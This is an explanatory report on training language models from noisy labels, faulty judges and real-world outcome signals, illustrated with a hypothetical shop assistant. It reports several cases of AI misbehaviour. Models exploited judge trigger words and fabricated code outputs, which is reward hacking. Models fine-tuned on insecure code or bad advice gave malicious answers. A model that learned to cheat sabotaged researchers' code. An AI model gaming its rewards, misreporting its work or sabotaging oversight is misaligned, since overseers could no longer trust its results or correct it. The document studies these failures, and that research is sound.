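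OLR lets the model train for a few passes through the data and records the model's most common answer to each problem, along with the share of attempts that give it. It replaces the label with that answer if the share has been rising and the answer was the most common one in more earlier passes than any other. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. The model scored 24.8 before training.

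| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with OLR | Active | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% inactive noise, the model still gained more than 11 points, presumably from the 80 problems with correct labels, but with 90% active noise it ended up worse than it started. Active noise also did more damage outside mathematics. At 50% noise, the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge was 49.1 with active noise and 57.2 with inactive noise.

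OLR improved the mathematics average in every setting, but by uneven amounts. At 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct, and dropping either of its two conditions lowered that accuracy by about 20 points. However, Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument for OLR assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong label. The shop's assistant gives the wrong mattress policy most of the time, so choosing its most common answer would confirm the error. OLR also needs answers that software can easily compare, such as numbers.

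Wrong labels from a log are active almost by definition. The model wrote the mattress answer itself, for example, and the next version will probably write it again.

### Whether reinforcement learning tolerates wrong rewards

Several studies have concluded that RL tolerates a lot of noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges, describes two of the best-known results. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely random rewards, and its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

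Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why it does so little harm when the judge sometimes reverses every reward in a group. Each reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, where A is the correct value. With 20% of groups reversed, the expected advantage is 60% of its correct value, and at 50% it is zero. In their experiments on simple Python problems, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within one point of the noise-free result at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially from 40%. The differences up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

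These errors were unusually mild because they affected whole groups, which preserves the contrast between good and bad answers, and because Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time the model returned to a problem. When they reversed the rewards of 10% of individual answers instead, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. When they used a small 4-billion-weight model as the judge, the best score was 0.704.

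Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of when noise merely slows learning and when it reverses it. As before, let T be the share of correct answers the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers it accepts. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, a correct answer earns T on average and a wrong answer earns F. What drives learning is the difference, T − F. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

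dp/dt = −η · (T − F)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except T − F is positive (or zero, if the model is always right or always wrong), so its sign decides the direction. If T is greater than F, wrong answers become rarer. If the two are equal, learning stops, and if F is greater, training makes the model worse. This is the same condition, T > F, that determines whether noisy labels remain informative. By the rough rates from Kongsilp's customer-service test, T − F was 0.44 for retail tasks and −0.24 for airline tasks, so RL with that judge would be expected to improve the model at the former and degrade it at the latter.

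To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| T − F | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
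| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of T − F did predict the direction. The theory also predicts that any judge with T greater than F eventually leads to the same final skill, only more slowly. At T − F = 0.5, training should need about twice as many steps. The experiment can't confirm this because it ended after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

That prediction fails even in theory when a KL penalty is used against forgetting, because training ends where the penalty for moving further from the old model balances the gain in reward. A noisier judge weakens the reward signal, so the model stops improving sooner and more training doesn't help. If the judge is misleading, the penalty limits how much worse the model gets. Protection against forgetting may therefore increase the harm from a mildly noisy log and reduce the harm from a very bad one.

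In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the view that RL is robust to noisy data. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained on supposedly incorrect answers came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct but had been marked wrong, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the software hadn't recognized a different way of writing the right one. They then searched the whole set using GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker and a second GPT-5 judge, removed 16.4% of it, and found no mislabeled answers in a final sample of 100.

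Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on clean data. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five improved training algorithms, one of them designed to correct for noise, did little better than plain GRPO when half the labels were wrong.

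Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made. In a sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 had errors, which they corrected by hand. Models with 32 to 685 billion weights were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one. This is the most relevant result for a deployed model, because the errors were real and the models were large.

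These findings mostly concern different kinds of noise. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were mistakes the model tends to make. Those labels are active, and the model earned rewards 149% higher on them than on clean data because it already favored many of the wrong answers. The theory doesn't contradict this, since it assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every correct answer, and equally likely to err on every wrong one.

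Shao and colleagues disagree with Zhu and Kang about how to interpret largely the same dataset, and the audit makes Zhu and Kang's interpretation more convincing. The gains from random rewards remain unexplained, though memorization may have contributed, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, which should be highly active noise. But moderate amounts did little harm to Qwen models on mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered well. Qwen deteriorated on graph puzzles once half of the labels were wrong, and so did Llama on mathematics. Models seem better able to withstand bad labels in subjects they already know, so the risk may be greater when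 a company wants to teach them something new.

There is little evidence on models other than Qwen. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped. T − F is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

### Errors that a model learns to exploit

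A judge's error rates can also change during training, because the model learns which answers the judge accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate judge, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors in the judging slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the judge instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate judge.

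Early in training, an ordinary answer is right about a fifth of the time, so its average reward is 0.2, while an answer with the trigger word always gets 1. RL therefore makes the trigger word more common. "Certainly" came before an otherwise normal calculation, so it did no direct harm. But soon nearly every answer got a reward, so the advantages fell to zero and the model stopped improving. With "Python", the model tended to write some code and then make up its output, and training made this more common along with the word.

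The judge's initial error rate did little to predict how badly training would go. In another experiment, the judge accepted answers that were close to the correct number. When it accepted only close answers on one side of that number, the range of errors halved but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty judge with an accurate one on some training steps. Using the accurate judge on one step in ten overcame most of the stall in the milder cases. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger.

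This happens with ordinary judges too. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model served as the judge, and 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But some faults are harmless. In another study they cover, weak software tests raised the training reward by about eight points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

If a judge counts thanks as success, the trigger could be a reassuring tone. Like "Certainly", reassurance is harmless when the answer is right. But telling customers that they can return whatever they like also earns thanks, and that trigger would be closer to "python". Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits shows that a model trained on real users can learn to exploit such gaps between what is rewarded and what is wanted.

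### When narrow errors change behavior broadly

Bad training examples can also affect a model's behavior in areas the training data never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. An extended version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

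The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it. One interpretation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere.

Training on ordinary bad advice can have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports broad misalignment in models trained on incorrect answers about subjects such as health and car maintenance. When the researchers mixed in correct answers, the misalignment appeared only once incorrect answers reached a threshold, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters of the data depending on the subject. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Given those thresholds, a log with 10% honest mistakes about returns seems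 unlikely to produce this effect, but if a judge passes mostly failures in some category, the share of wrong answers there could be high enough.

A judge that rewards cheating may be more dangerous than one that misses honest mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating on the tests. During later RL, two of the six began to cheat and their real performance collapsed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own RL program. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the researchers' code. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved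 when working as an agent.

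## Filtering wrong labels automatically

A developer can try to remove wrong labels before training. Suppose the furniture shop has 1,000 accepted conversations, 100 of them with a wrong answer. The shop runs them through a filter that catches 80% of the errors but also discards 10% of the correct answers, or 90 conversations. The remaining 830 conversations include 20 wrong answers, so the share of errors falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the filter misses the same kinds of errors that the model makes, and catches only 20% of them while still discarding 90 correct answers, 80 wrong answers remain among 890 conversations, or 9.0%.

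Discarding conversations at random would leave the error rate at 10%. Like the judge's original verdicts, filtering makes the data cleaner only if it removes a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. The shop can count the conversations the filter removed, but it can't tell from that count how many were wrong.

### Keeping examples with low loss

Networks learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so mislabeled examples tend to have a high loss early in training. Small-loss selection trains the model briefly, then continues on only the lowest-loss examples. The method depends on the errors being too scattered for the model to learn them early.

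A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. In 2018, Han and colleagues proposed co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss examples for the other. Two networks with different random starting weights should make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out wrong labels that the other would have kept. Two copies of the same pretrained language model are much more alike, which probably makes co-teaching less effective.

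*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested these older methods in fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to classify text. When 20% of the labels were wrong at random, about 81% of the examples that small-loss selection kept had correct labels, and when 40% were wrong, about 60% did. Picking examples at random would have done about as well. Co-teaching slightly raised the model's accuracy when the errors were artificial, but slightly lowered it on three datasets with real errors.

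| Data | Wrong labels | No filtering | Co-teaching | Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question (Trec) | 40%, artificial | 90.2 | 91.0 | 97.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 40%, artificial | 64.6 | 67.2 | 95.8 |
| Hausa texts | 50%, real | 49.8 | 46.5 | 60.1 |
| Yorùbá texts | 33%, real | 67.0 | 66.2 | 78.6 |
| AlleNoise | 15%, real | 65.8 | 65.3 | 76.3 |

Delora, Yuan and colleagues' own method, trains two LoRA adapters on the same data. One can change quickly at first and slowly later, so it mostly learns the correct labels, while the other does the reverse and learns the errors. An example counts as clean if its loss is lower under the first adapter. On Trec with 20% random errors, over 99% of the examples that Delora kept were correct, and it kept 95% of all the correct ones. However, Delora also used GPT-4o to supply examples for training the detector and to relabel the examples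 that the detector rejected. GPT-4o alone scores 91.5% on the film reviews, so its knowledge may account for much of the gain there.

Low loss is a worse guide to whether a label is correct when the training targets come from the model's own logs, because there it mainly indicates that an answer is typical of the model. Suppose the shop's assistant gives the wrong mattress policy 95% of the time and the correct one 5%. If each answer counts as a single choice, the wrong one has a loss of about 0.05 and the correct one a loss of about 3, so a low-loss filter would keep the wrong answer and discard the correct one.

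High loss is also ambiguous, because a correct answer to a hard question can have as high a loss as a wrong one. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) point out in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that small-loss selection may leave out the difficult borderline examples from which the model would learn most. The shop presumably wants to fine-tune its assistant on those examples in particular.

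A long answer can also be mostly right, so *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) removes suspect tokens (words or pieces of words) from the loss and trains on the rest. A developer would need some idea of which errors the data contain before choosing a filter. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to find names in text, using labels that large language models had written. They ignored some of the words on which the small model disagreed with its label. Using one rule for every kind of disagreement lowered the average score on a set of medical texts from 69.6 to 64.4, while a rule aimed only at names that the labels had missed raised it to 70.7. On a set of news texts, the best rule targeted words labeled as names.

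### Counting and correcting the errors

Confident learning estimates how often examples of one class are labelled as another. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) develops the method mainly on images, but it works with any model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of labels. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part. The developer repeats this for each part, so that every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it.

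Next, each label gets its own threshold, the average probability that the model gives the label on examples that carry it. Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations, with 600 labeled as successes and 400 as failures, and the thresholds are 0.8 for success and 0.6 for failure. If a conversation labeled as a success gets a probability of 0.7 for failure, the method counts it as a probable failure. If it gets 0.55 for success and 0.45 for failure, it reaches neither threshold and the method leaves it out. The counts might look like this:

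| | Probable success | Probable failure | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled success | 450 | 50 | 100 |
| Labeled failure | 30 | 270 | 100 |

Scaling each row up to its full size gives 540 and 60 in the top row and 40 and 360 in the bottom row, so the method estimates that 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The simplest version discards the 80 conversations it counted as probable errors. Another discards the 60 labeled successes and 40 labeled failures whose labels the model assigns the lowest probability. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used the same kind of count to find suspicious labels and then had people review them.

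Separate thresholds help when the model is generally more confident about one label than another. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find every error even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. But the proof assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. This assumption fails if nearly every customer who hears the wrong mattress policy says thanks. A model trained on those reactions will predict success for such conversations, so they end up among the 450 apparent successes and the method doesn't flag them. The method also needs a fixed list of possible labels, so a developer can't apply it to open-ended answers, only to verdicts on them, such as success or failure.

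Instead of discarding suspicious examples, a developer can correct the loss for the expected errors. This requires a noise transition matrix, a table of the probability of each recorded label given each true one. In the shop's estimate, 540 of 580 true successes have the label "success", or 93%, and so do 60 of 420 true failures, or 14%:

| | True success | True failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as success | 0.93 | 0.14 |
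| Recorded as failure | 0.07 | 0.86 |

If the model assigns a conversation a 50% chance of being a true success, the matrix implies a probability of 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5, or about 0.54, that its recorded label is "success". Training compares this probability with the recorded label. Because the matrix accounts for labeling errors, the model's own output can remain an estimate of whether the conversation truly succeeded. With enough data and the right matrix, a model can learn from noisy labels what it would have learned from clean ones.

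The label-noise transition matrix is hard to estimate. The traditional approach looks for anchor points, which are examples whose true label is almost certain, and estimates how often examples like them get each recorded label. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that a poor estimate at one such point can make a large part of the matrix inaccurate. They instead select a group of examples that very probably belong to a class and count their recorded labels. The error in the estimate is roughly a bias plus 1/√(γn), where n is the number of examples and γ is the minimum share that the method must select. With 10,000 examples, a γ of 1% makes the second term about 0.1, and a γ of 4% halves it. But a larger group usually includes a higher share of examples from other classes,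 which increases the bias.

de Juan and colleagues also assume class-conditional noise, while saying that the assumption has worked in practice on some data that violated it. Kongsilp's customer-service test is a hard case for it, because the judge there favored successes in the retail tasks but failures in the airline tasks. A single matrix averaged over both would be wrong for both, and for the airline it could even reverse which label is the more trustworthy. Separate matrices for retail and airline conversations would fix that, provided the developer knows where to divide the log.

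### Why the log alone cannot reveal the true labels

No algorithm can always tell from the log alone how many labels are wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of a large group of similar conversations. It could be that 70% of the answers were correct and the judge made no mistakes. It could also be that 50% were correct, and the judge accepted 90% of those and 50% of the wrong ones (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7). The log would look the same in both cases, however much data it contained. Statisticians describe this by saying that the true labels are not identifiable.

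Collecting several verdicts on each conversation can help. This group has three unknowns: the share of correct answers, the share of successes that the judge accepts, and the share of failures it accepts. One verdict per conversation gives only one number, the acceptance rate. With three verdicts, the developer can measure how often zero, one, two or all three were favorable. These four shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers, just enough to estimate the three unknowns. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in general, C possible labels require at least 2C − 1 noisy labels for each example. However, the three verdicts have to err independently, and the developer still has to assume that the judge is better than chance. Without that assumption, the same numbers would also fit if all successes and failures were swapped.

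A log usually has at most one reaction to each answer. Nguyen and colleagues get more labels for each answer by borrowing them from similar examples, which works if the errors in those examples are scattered. In the mattress case, the similar examples come from other customers who heard the same wrong policy and were also happy with it, so the borrowed labels repeat the error.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that the matrix can't be identified if the error rates can differ for every example, so they add the assumption that similar examples have similar matrices. Some clean data can replace this assumption. *InstanT* (2023) argues that under mild conditions, slightly more than three labeled examples per class are enough in theory to identify even a matrix that varies by example, though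 estimating it accurately could take many more. Every filter that works therefore relies on something besides the noisy labels, whether that is an assumption about the errors, a few examples that someone has checked, or another model's knowledge.

### Relabeling and weighting by reliability

Dropping an example because its answer is wrong also discards a useful request. Relabeling keeps the request and replaces the answer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment on Trec with 40% random errors, accuracy was 97.6% when GPT-4o relabeled the rejected examples and 94.3% when the method dropped them. GPT-4o received examples that the detector had classified as clean, which evidently helped, since it scored only 71.4% on Trec without them. Online Label Refinement relabeled examples with the trained model's own most common answer instead of using a stronger model.

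Relabeling with another model can't add information that the model lacks. GPT-4o can tell a question about a place from a question about a person, but it doesn't have the furniture shop's returns policy. If it rewrites the mattress answer, it may well repeat the same mistake in better prose. Relabeling also makes the mistake harder to detect, because the new label agrees with the model that wrote it and later filters may not flag it.

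When many people label the same data, it can help to weight them by their reliability. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating each annotator's error rates from how often the annotators agree with one another. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while fine-tuning the language model. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

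P(label y from annotator i) = βᵢ · P(y | question) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

Here K is the number of possible labels and βᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's reliability. If βᵢ is close to 1, a label that contradicts the model's prediction produces a large loss and a strong correction. If βᵢ is close to 0, the formula treats the label as a guess, and the model barely changes. Training adjusts the weights and every βᵢ together, so nobody has to identify the reliable annotators.

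Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, a model with 250 million weights reached 92.4% accuracy using REALM, compared with 84.7% using ordinary fine-tuning. With every worker's label, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid and Skene's method 91.6% and a majority vote 84.9%. The researchers built the training set from the most and least accurate workers, which made it unusually useful to know how reliable each worker was. On a dataset where all the annotators were about equally good, REALM made no real difference.

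Most users of a deployed model leave only one or two reactions, too few to estimate each person's reliability. A developer could instead treat each kind of reaction, such as thanks, silence or a thumbs up, as an annotator and estimate its reliability. REALM can also learn a separate reliability for each task, so thanks could count for more after a password reset than after a question about returns. But REALM estimates reliability by comparing labels with the predictions of a model trained on those same labels. If customers give thanks for an answer that states the wrong mattress policy, and the model has learned the same wrong policy, its predictions match the labels and the estimated reliability of thanks goes up. The estimates can also be wrong on two-label tasks. On one of them, REALM gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time a reliability of only 0.28.

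### Language models as judges

The methods so far need either a short list of possible labels or a loss that separates right labels from wrong ones. A language model can classify open-ended answers as correct or incorrect, which makes it the obvious filter for conversation logs, but its accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a leading commercial model on whether answers agreed with their source text, and the model was right 74.9% of the time.

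Even a judge like that could be useful. If it correctly classified 75% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones, and its errors were unrelated to the model's, it would keep 675 of the shop's 900 correct answers and 25 of the 100 wrong ones. The error rate would fall from 10% to 3.6%, but the shop would lose a quarter of its correct answers. So the shop should worry more about whether the judge is wrong on the same answers as the model than about how often it is wrong.

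A model that filters labels is likely to miss errors it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Some judges were also notably lenient toward models from the same company. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high scores to clinical text from another GPT model because neither can recognize the error. If the shop's assistant judged its own mattress answer without seeing the returns policy, it would have no basis for rejecting the answer.

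Judges also respond to features that have little to do with correctness. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges are known to favor answers because of their position, length, or resemblance to the judge's own writing. When judges rated how wordy a model was, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Developers often reverse the order of two answers or average several judges, which reduces random variation but leaves any bias the judges share.

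The natural reply is to use separate judges from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether such judges make separate mistakes. They had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted answers. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much independent evidence as

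n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

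In the shop's case, a second filter that also catches 80% of the errors and discards 10% of the correct answers would cut the remaining 20 wrong answers to 4 if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. It would leave 729 correct answers, for an error rate of 0.5%. If the two filters' mistakes instead had a correlation of 0.56, about 13 wrong answers would remain among 787 conversations, or 1.6%. The second filter would still help, but the error rate would be about three times as high as with independent mistakes.

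Choosing a different type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of judging model, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing six leading models with five small ones, which doubled the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make more mistakes, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

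Agreement between judges doesn't show whether they are independent. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, or because similar training gave them the same habits. Only comparing their answers with known correct ones can distinguish these cases.

### Whether selection beats random choice

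Several recent studies report that models perform better when trained on a selected part of the data than on all of it. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat those trained on the full set in nearly every evaluation. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), training on 10,000 selected examples from one of the noisier collections beat training on the whole collection by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.3 points with Qwen2.5. These results support training on less data, but comparison with a random subset of the same size is a fairer test of whether the selection method found the right examples.

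Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, from a collection of either 200,000 or 5.8 million, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The table shows the average score over the seven tasks.

| How the examples were chosen | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| At random, equally from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
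| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD (how little the question helps predict the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ (similarity to examples of the target task) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Three of these four methods did worse than random choice, and worse still when they had more data to choose from. Choosing the highest-loss examples worked worst, which fits the idea that many of them are errors or oddities, although Ivison and colleagues didn't test the lowest-loss ones. RDS+, the successful method, compares the model's internal representation of each candidate with its representation of a small trusted set, tens to hundreds of good examples from the target task. The loss-based methods used only the data and the model.

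These methods select examples for quality and relevance and don't look specifically for wrong labels, so a high-scoring example may still be mislabeled. Their advantage may also be smaller on a log, where most of the data already resemble the target task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) beat random selection only slightly when the training data and the target came from the same source. *LASER* (2025) beat its competitors in almost all settings but found no significant gain on a collection dominated by two of seven categories. It tested only one such imbalance, but a company's log is likely to be at least as lopsided.

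### Abstaining and checking a sample

The developer can let the judge abstain when its confidence is low and train only on the remaining examples. This removes many errors if the judge's confident decisions are more often correct, but it also removes hard and unusual examples, whether or not their labels are right. In the shop's log, 50 conversations give the wrong mattress policy and 10 give the correct one. A filter that keeps only the most common answer will discard the 10 and leave only wrong answers to that question. If the judge abstains on all 60, training won't reinforce the error, but it won't teach the correct policy either.

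Checking a small random sample is a more direct solution, because it provides the clean data that the log lacks. If someone with the returns policy at hand checks 200 of the conversations that passed the filter, they should find about 5 wrong answers when the true error rate is 2.4% and about 18 when it is 9.0%. That difference is large enough to tell the good filter from the one with the model's blind spots. Checking a random sample of the discarded conversations would show how many correct answers the filter removes. The curation is still automated, since nobody reads most of the training examples.

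A trusted sample can also help a developer choose between filters. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to pick one of four voting rules for a group of judges, using 100 human-labeled examples from each new dataset. On all eight datasets, it picked a plain majority vote over their own more elaborate filters. In a case like this, the sample would mainly help the developer learn how many errors the judges let through.

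The sample needs enough conversations from each category where the judge might fail. In a sample of 200 from the shop's log, only about 12 would concern mattresses, and a filter could get nearly all of those wrong and still look excellent overall. The shop could check more conversations about returns, but it would first have to suspect a problem there.

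## Checking examples against user behaviour and real outcomes

The furniture shop might first suspect that its assistant's mattress answers are wrong when customers start bringing unwrapped mattresses to the returns desk. A refused return is evidence about an earlier conversation that doesn't depend on how the customer, the assistant or a judge assessed the answer at the time. Test results, database records and edits that remain in a codebase can provide the same kind of evidence.

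Suppose, as before, that 50 customers heard the wrong policy and 10 heard the right one. Of the 50, 10 later try to return a mattress and are refused, which is strong evidence that the answers they got were wrong. The other 40 keep their mattresses, so their records contain no refused return. If the shop removes only the 10 conversations with refused returns from its training set, 40 of the remaining 50 mattress answers are still wrong, or 80%, compared with 83% before. A rule that accepts every conversation without a refused return lets through all the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. T/F is therefore only 1.25, so the absence of a refused return is weak evidence that an answer was right.

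The shop gains much more if it treats the refusals as evidence about the answer as well as about the ten customers. Ten refusals after one answer, and none after the other, are a good reason to reject all 50 conversations that gave the first answer. A signal that covers a fifth of the cases can correct the labels of the whole category, provided the shop can tell which conversations gave the same answer.

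### How outcome signals compare

The timings below are rough and depend on the product.

| Signal | When it arrives | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Seconds or minutes | Every attempt, where tests exist | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Final state of a database | When the task ends | Every task that changes a record | Bad advice that changes no record |
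| User's edit of a draft | Minutes or hours | Whenever someone revises the output | Errors the user overlooks |
| Edit that persists in a codebase | Hours to weeks | Most edits | Bugs that nobody has found yet |
| Repeated request | Minutes to days | Only when a user tries again | Users who give up |
| Return, refund or reopened case | Days to weeks | Rarely | Customers who never act on the advice |

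*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests whether agents with fixed weights can learn from such signals by keeping a memory. The weaker of its two kinds of feedback is a single bit that shows whether the final database matches the correct one. The study compares this to a customer confirming a resolution, a later check passing, or a person signing off the work. These are not equally reliable, since the mattress customer would have confirmed her resolution. A benchmark's designers also supply the correct final state to compare with. The shop's database may show that a refund went out, but not whether the customer was entitled to it.

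An edit contains more information, because it can supply the right answer. Suppose an employee reviews the assistant's draft email and changes "you can return it" to "you cannot return it". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to learn from this. The developer can train the model to produce the edited text, train it to prefer the edited text to the original, or use the size of the edit as a penalty in RL. Size can be misleading, though, because the employee's correction adds only three letters, while a change of tone might replace every sentence. The people who edit may also have different preferences from the people who use the model later.

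Slow signals can also arrive too late. If the shop releases a new version every night and refusals arrive over 30 days, 30 versions may learn from the mattress answer before all the evidence is in. With a new version every five hours, the number would be 144. The shop could hold back conversations about returns for a month, but it would lose the advantages of on-policy data. It could also train on quick signals and use slow ones to check them. After a month, it could count how often thanks came before a refused return on each topic, and stop relying on thanks for the topics where that happened often.

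Longer tasks bring slower feedback too. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They expect this feedback to be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. But it will also be harder to learn from, because one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor explains in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that this makes it difficult to work out which steps led to the reward.

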